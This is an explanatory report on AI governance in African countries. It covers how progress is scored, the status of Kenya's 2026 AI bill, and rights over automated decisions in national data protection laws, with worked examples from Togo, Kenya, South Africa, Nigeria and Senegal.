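# AI governance in African countries: how progress is assessed and why it has been slow

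## What is being assessed, and the six questions used to assess it

AI governance means the laws, policies, institutions and procedures a state uses to steer and limit the development and use of AI. In African countries, most of it is recent and most of it is non-binding. Many governments have published AI strategies, but few have passed AI-specific rules that a court could enforce. Comparing countries therefore takes some care, because a strategy, a law and a committee can each be counted as an achievement but do very different things for people affected by AI systems.

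In April 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language), a scheme that made emergency cash payments to people who had lost income in the COVID-19 lockdowns. It began with informal workers around the capital, Lomé. Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the rural poor, but the government had no register of who they were. The last census, from 2011, had no data on household wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the system they helped the government build instead.

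It worked in two steps. The researchers started with public estimates of relative wealth for each 2.4 by 2.4 kilometre square in Togo, which an earlier machine-learning project had derived from satellite images. They averaged these estimates for each of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the government chose the 100 poorest. It had money for only about 29% of the people who registered there, so a second model ranked individuals. To train it, the researchers surveyed 8,915 mobile phone subscribers, estimated how poor each one was from their answers, and fitted the model to predict those estimates from patterns of calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. The model then estimated the wealth of every subscriber on Togo's two networks. People who registered with a voter card from an eligible canton received the money if their estimated wealth was low enough.

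The researchers estimated that the model missed 53% of the poorest subscribers it should have identified. The other methods available to the government at the time would have missed between 59% and 78%. The model also could not score people without recent phone records. Only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men, and 27% of registrations matched no recent phone records. To protect privacy, Aiken and colleagues replaced phone numbers with codes and obtained consent from the people in their phone survey before linking their answers to phone records. However, the scores covered millions of subscribers who had not taken part in the survey.

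Suppose a farmer in one of those cantons applied in late 2020, got nothing, and wanted to know which rules governed the decision. Togo had no law on AI, but it did have a data protection law, *Loi n° 2019-014 relative à la protection des données à caractère personnel* (2019), which covers the state as well as companies. Article 27 forbids any decision that has legal effects for a person if it is based solely on automated processing meant to define that person's profile or assess aspects of their personality. It is arguable whether this helps the farmer, because a refusal of emergency cash may not count as a "legal effect", and the government could reply that the voter card and the canton also mattered, so the score was never the sole basis.

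A more practical difficulty was that the data protection authority, the public body meant to enforce the law, did not yet exist in working form. The law lets anyone take a matter to the authority, and requires the authority's permission to process personal data on public-interest grounds. Data Protection Africa's *Togolese Republic*, an undated country entry, lists the authority as required by law and "yet to be established". *Togo* (Bruce, 2025) puts its official launch at 28 March 2025, more than four years after the phone-based payments began.

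### Which instruments bind

A state can use several kinds of instrument to control a system of this sort, and Togo's data protection law contains or calls for most of them. The law itself is a statute. The National Assembly adopted it, the president promulgated it, and it creates duties for everyone within its scope. A bill is a draft statute and binds nobody until the legislature passes it.

Regulations rank below statutes but are also binding. The executive makes them under powers that a statute grants. Article 20 of the Togolese law, for instance, requires anyone who hands data processing to a contractor to choose one that offers sufficient guarantees, and leaves it to a regulation to define those guarantees. This arrangement is common and sensible, since a minister can update technical detail faster than a parliament can. But a statute can be in force while some of its provisions lack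 the detail they need, because nobody has written the regulations.

Guidelines explain how to comply. Article 49 requires the data protection authority to adopt measures and guidelines on the erasure of personal data. A guideline normally creates no duty of its own, but ignoring one is risky for an organisation because the regulator that wrote it will probably interpret the statute the same way when handling a complaint.

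A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing, using and governing AI. It may promise a law, a budget or a new agency, but it does not by itself create legal duties, and the farmer could not have relied on one in court. Institutions are organisations rather than rules, and what each can do depends on the text that set it up. A data protection authority with a statutory power to refuse permission can stop a project, but an advisory task force appointed by a minister cannot.

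A binding instrument creates legally enforceable duties, while a non-binding one states aims, principles or advice. A binding instrument is not necessarily effective. Article 27 was binding in Togo throughout 2020, but there was no authority to enforce it. A non-binding strategy with funding and a competent ministry might have changed more that year. Still, when a government breaks its own strategy, the usual remedy is political, and the farmer who lost out has little political influence.

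The African Union, which succeeded the Organisation of African Unity in 2002, has 55 member states. Heads of state meet in its Assembly, ministers meet in its Executive Council, and a Commission serves as its secretariat. An early edition of the Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* provides for "regulations" and "directives", which member states must carry out or face sanctions, and for recommendations, declarations and resolutions, which only guide them. The Union's AI policies are guidance and do not bind a member state as its own law does, so a Togolese citizen could not have invoked one against the ministry that ran Novissi.

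### The six questions

Several organisations now score countries on AI governance. The South African research group ALT Advisory published an early attempt to cover the whole continent, *AI Governance in Africa*, in September 2022. Tara Davis, Murray Hunter, Zahra Abba Omar and Wendy Trott researched it as part of a project on safeguarding fundamental rights where AI is used, with support from the Africa Digital Rights Fund. They wanted to know what measures African countries were taking in response to AI, and they cite Togo's cash aid as an example of AI already in use. In its summary, *New report maps the state of AI governance in Africa*, the partner firm Power Singh Inc. hoped the findings would prompt discussion and action on appropriate regulation.

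The team reviewed the AI instruments it could find in African countries, read them alongside international tools, and added data protection law because AI systems so often run on personal data. Out of this it developed six questions, and it put them to all 55 territories that the African Union recognises as countries, the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic among them. In plain words, and with the answers for Togo, they are:

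| Question | What it looks for | Does it bind? | Togo, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a law specifically about AI? | A statute in force whose main subject is AI | Yes | No |
| Does data protection law give people rights over automated decisions? | A right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a machine alone, or a similar protection | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a national AI strategy? | An adopted government plan for AI | No | No |
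| Is there a draft AI policy? | A draft, or a consultation paper, that leads towards a strategy or builds on one | No | No |
| Is there an expert body on AI? | A commission, task force or similar group to guide adoption | Depends on its powers | No |
| Is AI a priority in the national development plan? | A place for AI in the government's current plan for the economy and society | No | Partial |

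The third column is an addition to the original scheme. It helps in interpreting the results because only the first two questions are about binding law. In 2022, Sierra Leone had three "yes" answers, for its strategy, its expert body and its development plan, but "no" on both legal questions. Togo had one "yes", for a right in a statute. Sierra Leone is well ahead by number of "yes" answers, but Togo is ahead, at least on paper, on whether a person can challenge an automated decision.

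Each question could be answered "yes", "no", "partial" or "unknown". ALT Advisory used only publicly available information and last updated its research in June 2022. It marked a country "yes" only where it had clear evidence that an instrument existed, either the document itself or verifiable news reports that pointed to it. It gave no written definition of "partial", so the meaning has to be inferred from the cases. It marked Mauritius "partial" on AI legislation because of licensing rules that cover one use of AI, in investment and portfolio management. It marked Uganda "partial" on strategy because of a plan about the "fourth industrial revolution" that discusses AI at length among other technologies. "Unknown" appears only twice, for Egypt and Equatorial Guinea, both on data protection law.

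The rule guards against mistaking a minister's announcement for a policy. But a "no" in the table means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a country that has done nothing gets the same answer as one with a finished but unpublished draft. A survey by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which ALT Advisory reports beside its own results, shows how much this matters. Thirteen of the 32 countries that answered UNESCO had launched AI strategies, while ALT Advisory looked at 55 countries and could confirm four. Looser definitions of a strategy may explain some of the gap. The researchers thought that many initiatives were not yet public, either because governments were working on them out of public view or because they were slow to finish. They found this worrying in itself, since the public can neither take part in nor oversee a policy it cannot see.

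### What the answers leave out

ALT Advisory recorded only whether instruments existed and left the analysis of their substance to later work. A vague right with wide exceptions therefore counts as a "yes", just as a precise right backed by a regulator does. ALT Advisory warns in its conclusion that "progress cannot be measured purely in numbers", because a policy's quality and underlying logic matter equally. The researchers also expected governments' strategies to favour growth and competitiveness and give too little thought to human rights, which cannot be determined by asking only whether a strategy exists.

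Kenya has since become a harder case than Togo. In 2022 it had a "yes" for both rights over automated decisions and an expert body. Two years later its government was preparing a new public health insurer, the Social Health Authority, which asks households dozens of questions about how they live and what they own, uses machine learning to predict their income from the answers, and charges them a percentage of the prediction. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) reports that journalists rebuilt the model and found that it systematically overcharged the poorest and undercharged the wealthiest. According to Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, who worked on the same investigation for the outlet Africa Uncensored, consultants had called the system "inequitable" just before its launch and attributed part of the problem to outdated survey data that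 included too few poor households. David Khaoya, who worked on the system early on, told them that the government had chosen to assess the rich correctly even if that meant overcharging the poor, because it expected poor people to contest overcharges but rich people never to report undercharges. The authority rejects the criticism. People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026) quotes its position that the system is fairer than the old one and protects low-income households.

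The journalists asked the authority how the system worked, and it refused to tell them until a complaint to Kenya's Ombudsman forced it to comply. None of the six questions covers access to information or an ombudsman. General laws of this kind can do much to govern AI without mentioning it, so a row of "no" answers does not prove that people have no protection. Kenya had two "yes" answers, and a contested system still went live there.

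### The 2022 baseline

ALT Advisory found that no African country had dedicated AI legislation, though Mauritius came closest. Most of the governance it could confirm was data protection law, which in 30 countries gave people some right over automated decisions. Only four countries had adopted a national AI strategy.

These findings describe June 2022 and are best used as a baseline for measuring change. Togo's "no" on strategy, for example, would probably now be a "yes". In July 2026, allAfrica's *Togo* (2026) described a government project to build AI models for the country's local languages as part of Togo's national AI strategy, and the 2022 evidence rule accepted a verifiable news report as sufficient evidence.

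The answer on automated decisions would still be "yes", although more has changed in this area. The data protection authority, which did not exist when people applied to Novissi, presented a roadmap in October 2026, which allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026) summarises. Togo now requires prior authorisation for the large-scale collection of biometric data and for transfers of data outside the West African regional bloc, and it plans to train data protection officers, lawyers and engineers over the next three years. Having a working authority may matter more to a person in the farmer's position than a new strategy, but it would not change any of the answers to the six questions.

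## How to decide whether a country has an AI law

In ALT Advisory's 2022 results, no African country had an AI law, and only Mauritius was rated "partial", for its 2021 licensing rules on investment services that use AI. Since then, legislators in several countries have proposed AI laws, and assessors can easily mistake a proposal for a law. They can avoid most of this confusion by asking, in order, whether there is a text, whether AI is its main subject, whether the legislature has enacted it, whether it is in force, and whether anyone enforces it.

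### The five tests

An assessor should ask for a text, because a minister's promise of an AI law shows only an intention, which can change. Even a bill number may not be enough. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) lists several AI bills before the National Assembly but notes that their full texts are not publicly available. A published text lets outsiders check what has been proposed, but it does not show that the government supports it. In Kenya, for instance, individual senators sponsor many bills.

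AI should also be the text's main subject. A directive under Nigeria's data protection act, in effect since September 2025, requires organisations that deploy AI to test it in low-risk settings, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. But the directive is about personal data, so it is not dedicated AI legislation. According to Buza and Taha, Japan's AI law of 2025 provides for research funding, ethical guidelines and a strategy office, and imposes no obligations on AI providers. Japan would still pass this test, even though its law requires less of companies than the Nigerian directive does.

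Enactment means that the legislature has passed the text and, where the constitution requires it, the head of state has signed it. This can take years. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bills Tracker as at 07.08.2026* (2026), the Technopolis Bill, on technology cities, was published in February 2024. The Senate passed it with amendments in November 2025, the National Assembly accepted the amendments in April 2026, and the bill received assent that May. Enactment settles a law's wording, but people may not have to comply with it yet.

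An assessor needs to know which provisions of a law apply and from when, because a law can be in force before all of its provisions apply. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028.

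To judge whether a law is enforced, an assessor looks for a regulator with staff and a budget that has carried out inspections or issued orders or fines. In 2020, Togo had a ban on certain automated decisions but no authority in place to apply it. For Mauritius, an assessor would check whether the regulator has granted, refused or withdrawn licences under the 2021 rules. Even a long record of enforcement does not prove that people are safer, because a regulator can spend its time on missing paperwork.

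### What Kenya's bill would do

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 is a good case for practising these tests because its contents and much of its progress are public. Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, is sponsoring it. Clyde & Co's *Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill* (2024) describes a 2023 bill that also aimed to regulate robotics and AI, although news reports have called the 2026 bill Kenya's first attempt at an AI law.

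Two documents set out the contents of Kenya's AI bill. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) summarises it but has no official legal status. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a law firm's commentary, reproduces the clauses.

The bill would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The Public Service Commission would interview applicants and send three names to the president, who would appoint one with Parliament's approval for a five-year term, renewable once. The office could inspect systems and records, summon witnesses, investigate complaints, issue enforcement notices and impose administrative fines. It would also keep a public register of high-risk systems. The bill describes the office as independent, but the president could remove the commissioner on a minister's recommendation, for reasons that include incompetence. The Public Service Commission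 would have to investigate first, and the commissioner would have a chance to respond, which offers some protection against removal just because a minister dislikes a decision.

The commissioner would sort AI systems into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Clause 25 bans systems of unacceptable risk but defines them only as systems that "pose severe threats". It names no banned practice, whereas the EU's Act names several, such as social scoring. High risk covers systems in "critical sectors", which include health, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. That could include a credit-scoring model and an app that advises farmers on planting. The minister responsible for information and communications technology (ICT) would define the categories in regulations, so even after Parliament passed the bill, the scope of the ban would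 be unclear until the minister issued them.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment. They would also have to make each system's decisions explainable and keep records of its data and performance for at least five years. The commissioner would review public bodies' assessments. If these clauses had been law when Kenya's Social Health Authority launched its model for predicting household incomes, the authority would probably have had to submit an assessment. It would also have had to tell the affected households about the system's purpose and limitations, even if nobody had complained to the Ombudsman.

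The duty to label AI-generated content, in clause 26, applies only to high-risk systems. If such a system generates or manipulates images, voices or likenesses, its provider or deployer must obtain explicit consent from the person concerned and ensure that the output is clearly labelled as AI-generated. It is a separate offence for anyone to generate or distribute AI content using a person's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if the content causes or is likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation or a breach of privacy.

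The bill sets two levels of maximum penalty. The heavier is a fine of KES 5 million (about $38,000), two years in prison, or both. It applies to operating a banned system, deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment, and the offence over images and voices, among others. It also applies to failing to carry out a workforce impact assessment, which the bill requires when a system is likely to affect employment. The lighter penalty is a fine of KES 1 million, six months in prison, or both, for offences such as failing to make the required disclosures or obstructing the commissioner. Company directors and officers who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

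The text also contains problems that a summary would not show. Clause 35 lists the offences, but its penalties apply to offences "under section 34", which is about compliance by public bodies and contains no offences. Defence lawyers would certainly use this error. Oraro describes the commissioner's ethical guidelines as non-binding best practice, but clause 35 makes it a crime, punishable by prison, to contravene them if bias, discrimination or harm results.

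An assessor who relied on press accounts instead of these clauses would misdescribe the bill. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) quotes a rule against developing or operating a high-risk system without a commission's approval, and gives a maximum prison term of three years. The Senate's bill has a commissioner instead of a commission, contains no such approval rule and sets the maximum at two years. Tech Policy Press' *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* describes a duty to label any AI-generated content that resembles real people, places or events, which is much wider than clause 26. It also describes the deepfake offence as covering content intended to deceive, defame or incite violence, but clause 35 requires no such intent. Some of these writers may have worked from another draft.

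### What happened to it in the Senate

The Senate published the bill on 19 February 2026, and Buza and Taha count it as introduced that month. The formal process in the chamber began with the first reading on 2 April. The Senate then sent the bill to the Standing Committee on Information, Communication and Technology, which had 30 days to report, until 2 May. Ngugi (2026) reported on 21 April, in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, that the public could comment on the bill.

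The committee missed its deadline. Parliament of Kenya's tracker for 7 August shows no report from it and places the bill "at Second Reading Stage". The second reading is the debate and vote on a bill's general principles. The tracker gives no date for one, so the phrase can wrongly suggest that the bill had passed this stage. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), an entry in an independent bill tracker last updated on 10 August, also lists no vote.

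On 16 October Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that the committee had rejected the bill. The committee thought the penalties were too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for such a young sector, and that together they would push local developers out of the market. On 4 December Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed because a national policy should come first. Most likely, both articles describe the same decision, which the committee had reached by mid-October and the press covered again in December as a recommendation to the full Senate. However, the committee may have considered the bill twice.

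Either way, a committee's recommendation "not to proceed" does not end a bill, because the decision remains with the Senate. Parliament of Kenya's tracker shows that senators defeated two bills at second reading on 4 August 2026, including a mining bill that Nyamu had also sponsored, and that an energy bill ended in March when its sponsor withdrew it. Unless the Senate has since voted down the AI bill or Nyamu has withdrawn it, its formal status in early December 2026 is pending, with its committee opposed. The next edition of the tracker should show whether either has happened. The official register, Kenya Law's *Bills*, lists only each bill's title and date, so it can confirm that a bill exists but not whether it is still pending.

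The committee's two reasons call for different remedies. Its complaint about heavy duties has some basis in the bill's text. The disclosure duties in clause 28 apply to every AI system whatever its risk, so two founders with a harmless chatbot could in principle face six months in prison for an incomplete notice. Courts rarely impose maximum sentences for minor breaches, and Oraro considered the punishments "reasonable and proportionate", but that may not reassure a small company without a lawyer. The Senate could amend the bill to address this, for example by exempting low-risk systems and replacing most of the prison terms with fines.

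Amending the bill would not meet the committee's demand for a policy first, and even a mild bill would face the same objection. Kenya already has an AI strategy for 2025–2030, with a roadmap for carrying it out, but the government was still consulting the public on a draft of its AI and Emerging Technologies Policy in July 2026. If the committee means that policy, the timing of any future bill depends on how quickly the government finishes it.

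### How to code the harder cases

A strict assessor answers "yes" only for a statute in force whose main subject is AI, and "no" for everything else. A lenient assessor also allows "partial" for a measure that falls short in one respect, such as an AI bill not yet enacted or binding AI rules for a single sector. ALT Advisory, for example, marked Mauritius "partial".

| Country | Instrument | Strict | Lenient |
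|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | Licensing rules of 2021 for AI-enabled investment services | No | Partial |
| Kenya | AI bill, with its Senate committee against it | No | Partial, until the Senate defeats it or the sponsor withdraws it |
| Morocco | Two AI bills in parliament | No | Partial |
| Nigeria | AI bills without public texts; rules on AI in banking | No | Partial, for the banking rules |
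| Ethiopia | National AI policy and AI institute; any draft law lacks a public text | No | No |
| Gabon | Proposed AI chapter in the communications code | No | No now; partial if enacted |
| Chad | Bill to extend the data authority's powers to AI | No | No now; partial if enacted |

Like Kenya, Morocco has proposed AI legislation but not passed it, though Morocco has two competing bills. The first, introduced in the House of Representatives, would ban AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, set design and testing requirements, require authorisation for AI in critical infrastructure and create a national committee. The second, before the House of Councillors, would set up a national agency for AI governance. Having a second bill does not necessarily bring Morocco closer to a law, and parliament may have to choose between the committee and the agency.

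Counting bills is even less informative in Nigeria. One bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in October 2024, merges four earlier proposals and would create a regulatory authority. A Senate bill of February 2025 would create a national AI commission, and another House bill, of October 2025, would regulate the development and use of AI more generally. Such bills are hard to follow in official records. The official page for a broader proposal on the digital economy, Nigeria's National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025), lists both the first and second readings as "Not Available". Buza and Taha report that the 2024 version passed its first reading in both chambers.

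Nigeria earns its "partial" rating for rules it has already adopted. In June 2025 the central bank issued standards for automated systems that detect money laundering. They require a yearly independent check of the AI models' accuracy, fairness and bias, and from March 2028 every regulated financial institution must use such systems. If licensing rules for AI-enabled investment services make Mauritius "partial", these standards should probably do the same for Nigeria. A strict assessor could fairly reject both as financial regulation rather than AI law, but accepting only one would be inconsistent.

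A communications code from Nigeria's telecoms regulator is a less certain example. From August 2026, it was due to require internet providers to notify the regulator before using certain AI tools. In July the communications ministry called for existing rules to stay unchanged until it had a harmonised policy, so the start date may slip. An assessor should confirm that the code has taken effect before counting it.

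Ethiopia presents an earlier problem, which is whether there is a draft law to read. Buza and Taha include Ethiopia in their comparison of legislative proposals but list none for it. They do list a 2024 national AI policy and an AI institute with the authority to formulate further policies, both of which are relevant to other questions in ALT Advisory's scheme. An assessor can't code an unpublished draft law. If the government publishes one, the lenient answer would change to "partial".

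Gabon would put AI rules in a communications code, and Chad would put them in a law on its data authority's powers. A strict assessor would still answer "no" after enactment, because neither law is mainly about AI. The strict approach is weakest here because it would overlook Chad's route, which could produce working oversight of AI sooner than Kenya's if the data authority has the staff. Chad's bill would give the job to a body that the law already provides for, while Kenya's would need a new office, a budget and a commissioner before anyone could enforce it. Ghana may raise the same problem later. Its draft Emerging Technologies Bill, which the government has not yet submitted to Parliament, would set up an agency with an AI division that could make rules for safe deployment.

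### The position in December 2026

In the broadest recent comparison, Buza and Taha found that none of the nine countries they examined had adopted a comprehensive AI law as of July 2026, the same result as in 2022. The countries were Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. Egypt had a national AI strategy and an accompanying governance framework, but no statute. Kenya's bill has since moved further from adoption.

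This finding covers only "comprehensive" laws, a narrower category than laws whose main subject is AI. A short statute on deepfakes, for example, could pass the five tests without being comprehensive. The comparison also leaves out 46 of the African Union's 55 members, including Namibia, Mauritius, Gabon and Chad, and anything legislatures have done since July. The claim that no African country has an AI law is therefore well supported for nine countries up to the middle of 2026, but less certain for the whole continent in December.

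To determine whether Namibia has an AI law, or to update the answer for Egypt, an assessor would search the official gazette for an act on AI and a notice bringing it into force, then check parliament's list for pending bills. One gazette entry is enough to prove that a law exists. If the assessor finds none, the answer should include the date of the last gazette checked.

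## How to check data protection law for rights over automated decisions

African countries have few rules written for AI, so a person whom an AI system has treated unfairly will usually have to rely on data protection law. This law covers many of the systems that matter most to individuals, since credit scores, hiring filters and benefit checks all use personal data. Data Protection Africa's *Which African data protection laws regulate AI?*, an undated page on ALT Advisory's data protection site, calls it "usually the only form of governance currently in effect". Templars' *Legal Boundaries of AI Driven Recruitment in Nigeria* (2025) found no Nigerian statute that mainly governs AI tools, so it based its advice to employers on the country's data protection act and the act's implementing directive.

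ALT Advisory's second question is about data protection law's right over decisions made by a machine alone. This right is narrower than it sounds, because its conditions and exceptions determine whether anyone can use it.

### What the right covers

Article 14.5 of the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, is a good place to start because it contains the basic form of the right. The right applies only when four conditions are all met.

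For the right to apply, there must be a decision. A phone company that calculates and stores a customer's credit score has not yet made a decision, but a lender that refuses a loan because of the score has. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. The processing must be intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of the individual, such as reliability or health. The decision must also have legal effects for the person or affect them substantially. Cancelling a driving licence has a legal effect, while rejecting a job application may have no legal effect but still affect the person substantially.

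National laws often change one of these conditions. Togo's ban, for example, covers only decisions with legal effects. Under the Malabo wording, the farmer who got no emergency cash in 2020 could have argued that going without the money was a substantial effect.

Article 14.5 of the Malabo Convention has no exceptions, but it does not give people a right to an explanation or a human review. The treaty, in force since 2023, binds only the states that have ratified it, so most people depend on their own country's statute.

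### How Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria wrote it

Three national clauses show how much the right can vary: section 35 of Kenya's 2019 *Data Protection Act* (Kenya Law), section 71 of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013*, known as POPIA (LawLibrary, 2013), and section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023).

| | Kenya | South Africa | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
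| Type of processing | Any solely automated processing, including profiling | Solely automated processing meant to profile a person, for example their creditworthiness, health or conduct | Any solely automated processing, including profiling |
| Effect on the person | Legal or significant | Legal or substantial | Legal or similarly significant |
| Exception for contracts | Decision is necessary for the contract | Decision is connected with the contract, and the person got what they asked for or has safeguards | Decision is necessary for the contract |
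| Exception for other laws | A law with suitable safeguards | A law or code of conduct with suitable safeguards | A written law with suitable safeguards |
| Exception for consent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards | Written notice, then reconsideration or a new decision that is not solely automated | A chance to make representations, with enough information about the system's logic to do so | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a way to contest the decision |

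The type of processing a law covers matters for systems that punish people without profiling them. In March 2026 Kenya's transport authority launched a system that used cameras, AI and number plate recognition to detect traffic offences and notify motorists by text message, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch*. A fine clearly has legal effects, but it is debatable whether a camera that records a speeding offence is evaluating the driver. The Malabo and South African wording might therefore not cover such a system, although a lawyer could point out that South Africa's list of profiles includes "conduct". Kenya's wording does not have this gap, because profiling is only one example of the processing it covers.

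South Africa's clause is wider in one respect because it protects "him, her or it", so companies can use it as well as individuals. This may matter to a small business that wants credit.

The exceptions also work differently in Kenya and South Africa. Kenya's exceptions remove only the general right in the first part of section 35. The duties to notify the person in writing, and to reconsider or retake the decision on request, come later in the section and have no exceptions. On a plain reading, a Kenyan lender that can rely on a contract or on consent must still do both. South African law makes its safeguards a condition of the contract exception, so an organisation that turns down a request and offers no safeguards cannot use that exception.

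### A refused loan, with and without a clerk

Suppose a market stallholder uses a phone app to apply for a loan to buy goods to sell. The lender's model calculates a score from the stallholder's mobile money records and rejects the application within seconds. Nobody at the company looks at it.

In Kenya the refusal would almost certainly count as significant. The *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July by the country's data protection authority, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, lists credit among the decisions that significantly affect people. The lender would probably reply that automation was necessary for the contract, or that the trader had consented to it when installing the app.

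The Office's guidance weakens both replies. Its discussion of the legal grounds for using personal data allows a lender to rely on a contract only for processing that the contract needs, not for processing that is merely convenient. The guidance also treats consent as unsuitable when people must give it to get a service. The same reasoning should apply to the exceptions in section 35, though a court might disagree. Under Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations*, a lender that relies on consent must mention any automated decision-making when it asks for that consent.

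Even if one of the exceptions applies, the trader can expect written notice that a machine alone made the decision. The trader may then ask the lender either to "reconsider" or to take a new decision that is not solely automated. The trader should ask for the new decision, because a lender could arguably reconsider by running the same model again. Section 35 does not require the lender to explain the score, but the Office expects lenders to give the main factors on request.

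In South Africa the trader would easily meet the profiling condition, because POPIA lists creditworthiness. The lender could use the contract exception more easily than in Kenya, where the decision must be necessary for concluding a contract rather than just connected with it. Because the lender refused the request, it would have to let the trader make representations and explain enough of the model's logic for the trader to do so. The trader might then be able to show, for instance, that the model had counted a relative's debts. But section 71 does not expressly require a person to review the case or the lender to decide again.

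In Nigeria the lender could use the same exceptions as in Kenya. The trader would have a right to human intervention and to contest the refusal, but section 37 does not require the lender to reveal that a machine made the decision, and a trader who does not know this is unlikely to contest it. Nigeria's remedies are strong as written. The data protection commission can order compensation and impose a penalty on the largest class of data users of up to the greater of ₦10 million or 2% of annual gross revenue. The trader can also sue for damages.

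Now suppose the lender hires a clerk who sees a name, a score and a recommendation, and clicks "approve" on every recommendation, several hundred times a day. The trader gets the same refusal for the same reasons. But because a human has taken part, the lender can argue in all three countries that the decision is no longer based "solely" on automated processing. If that argument succeeds, the trader loses the right and the safeguards that depend on it, including the Kenyan notice and the South African information about the model's logic.

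Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much human involvement is enough. Juta's *Vetting and Screening Data Subjects Under POPIA*, a South African commentary, explains "solely" as "no human involvement", which would favour the lender. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner defines automated decision-making as deciding without *meaningful* human involvement, and tells organisations to set standards for their reviewers' authority, competence and information. Review by a clerk who never sees the mobile money records, or who may not depart from the score, would probably not count as meaningful. A trader in Lagos or Johannesburg would have to persuade a regulator or judge to read "solely" the same way.

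This is also difficult to prove. Useful evidence would include how long the clerk spends on each file, what the clerk can see, how often the clerk overrules the model and what happens when they do. A low rate of overruling is suspicious but not conclusive, since the model might usually be right. The lender holds all this evidence, so the trader needs a regulator that can demand it. Nigeria's commission can order people to produce documents, and South Africa's regulator can summon witnesses and compel them to produce records.

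A checklist annexed to the Kenyan guidance offers a simpler solution by calling for human review of any system that makes *or significantly contributes to* decisions about people. Under that standard, the lender could not escape the requirement by adding a clerk. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool, and section 35 still contains the word "solely", so closing the gap securely would take an amendment.

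### Thirty countries or twenty-five

Sources disagree on how many countries have the right. ALT Advisory's 2022 table has a "yes" for 30 countries, and its rows add up to that total. Data Protection Africa's later page covers 36 countries with data protection laws. It lists 25 that give some protection, three that give partial protection (Botswana, Madagascar and Uganda) and eight that appear to give none (Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Malawi, Mali, Senegal, Seychelles and Tunisia).

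The net fall of five reflects at least nine changes. Côte d'Ivoire, Mali, Senegal and Tunisia went from "yes" to "no", and Botswana, Madagascar and Uganda went from "yes" to "partial". That leaves 23 of the original 30, so at least two other countries must have joined the list. Four legislatures are unlikely to have repealed the right in so short a time, which suggests a coding error in one of the two counts.

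Senegal's statute shows that the "yes" recorded for the country in 2022 was correct and the conflicting count is wrong. Article 48 of the *Loi sur la protection des données à caractère personnel*, law 2008-12, forbids any decision with legal effects for a person based solely on automated processing meant to define their profile or evaluate aspects of their personality. The clause is easy to overlook because it has no heading of its own and comes straight after a rule on direct marketing, in a part of the law about special categories of data.

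The law does not seem to have lapsed either. Senegal's data protection authority (CDP) still relied on it in its September quarterly bulletin, *Avis Trimestriel* (2025). The bulletin cites Article 46 for the authority's power to inspect, but in the copy of the law that contains Article 48, the inspection powers are in Articles 25 to 27. The numbering may differ between versions, so an assessor should record a clause's wording as well as its number.

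Senegal's "yes" is weak, though. Like Togo's, its ban covers only decisions with legal effects, and a refused loan may not have any. Article 48 also provides that a decision about a contract does not count as solely automated if the person had a chance to comment, so a Senegalese lender might need only a comment box in its app rather than a clerk. The rule for courts is stricter. A ruling that assesses someone's behaviour cannot be based on automated personality assessment at all, because that sentence of the article omits the word "solely".

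With Senegal corrected, the later count becomes 26 countries with protection and seven without. If the answers for Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Tunisia were also wrong, the number with protection would rise to 29. Those three answers should stay marked as disputed until someone checks the statutes. Neither count includes a column for article numbers, which would have let any reader check the answers in minutes.

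A reasonable rule for borderline cases is to answer "yes" if a statute in force gives individuals a right or safeguard against solely automated decisions. The assessor would record separately whether the statute covers substantial effects, which exceptions it has and whether a human must review the case. Senegal and Kenya would then both get a "yes", and the separate records would show how their laws differ.

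### How many laws and authorities there are

The number of data protection laws is uncertain as well. Brookings (2024), an American think tank, counted about 36 across 54 countries in March 2024. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) gave 35 in October 2025. In May 2026, iAfrica (2026) reported that a study by the Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan digital policy organisation, and the French development agency AFD had put the total at around 45 laws and 39 operational data protection authorities. There were fewer than ten such authorities in 2015.

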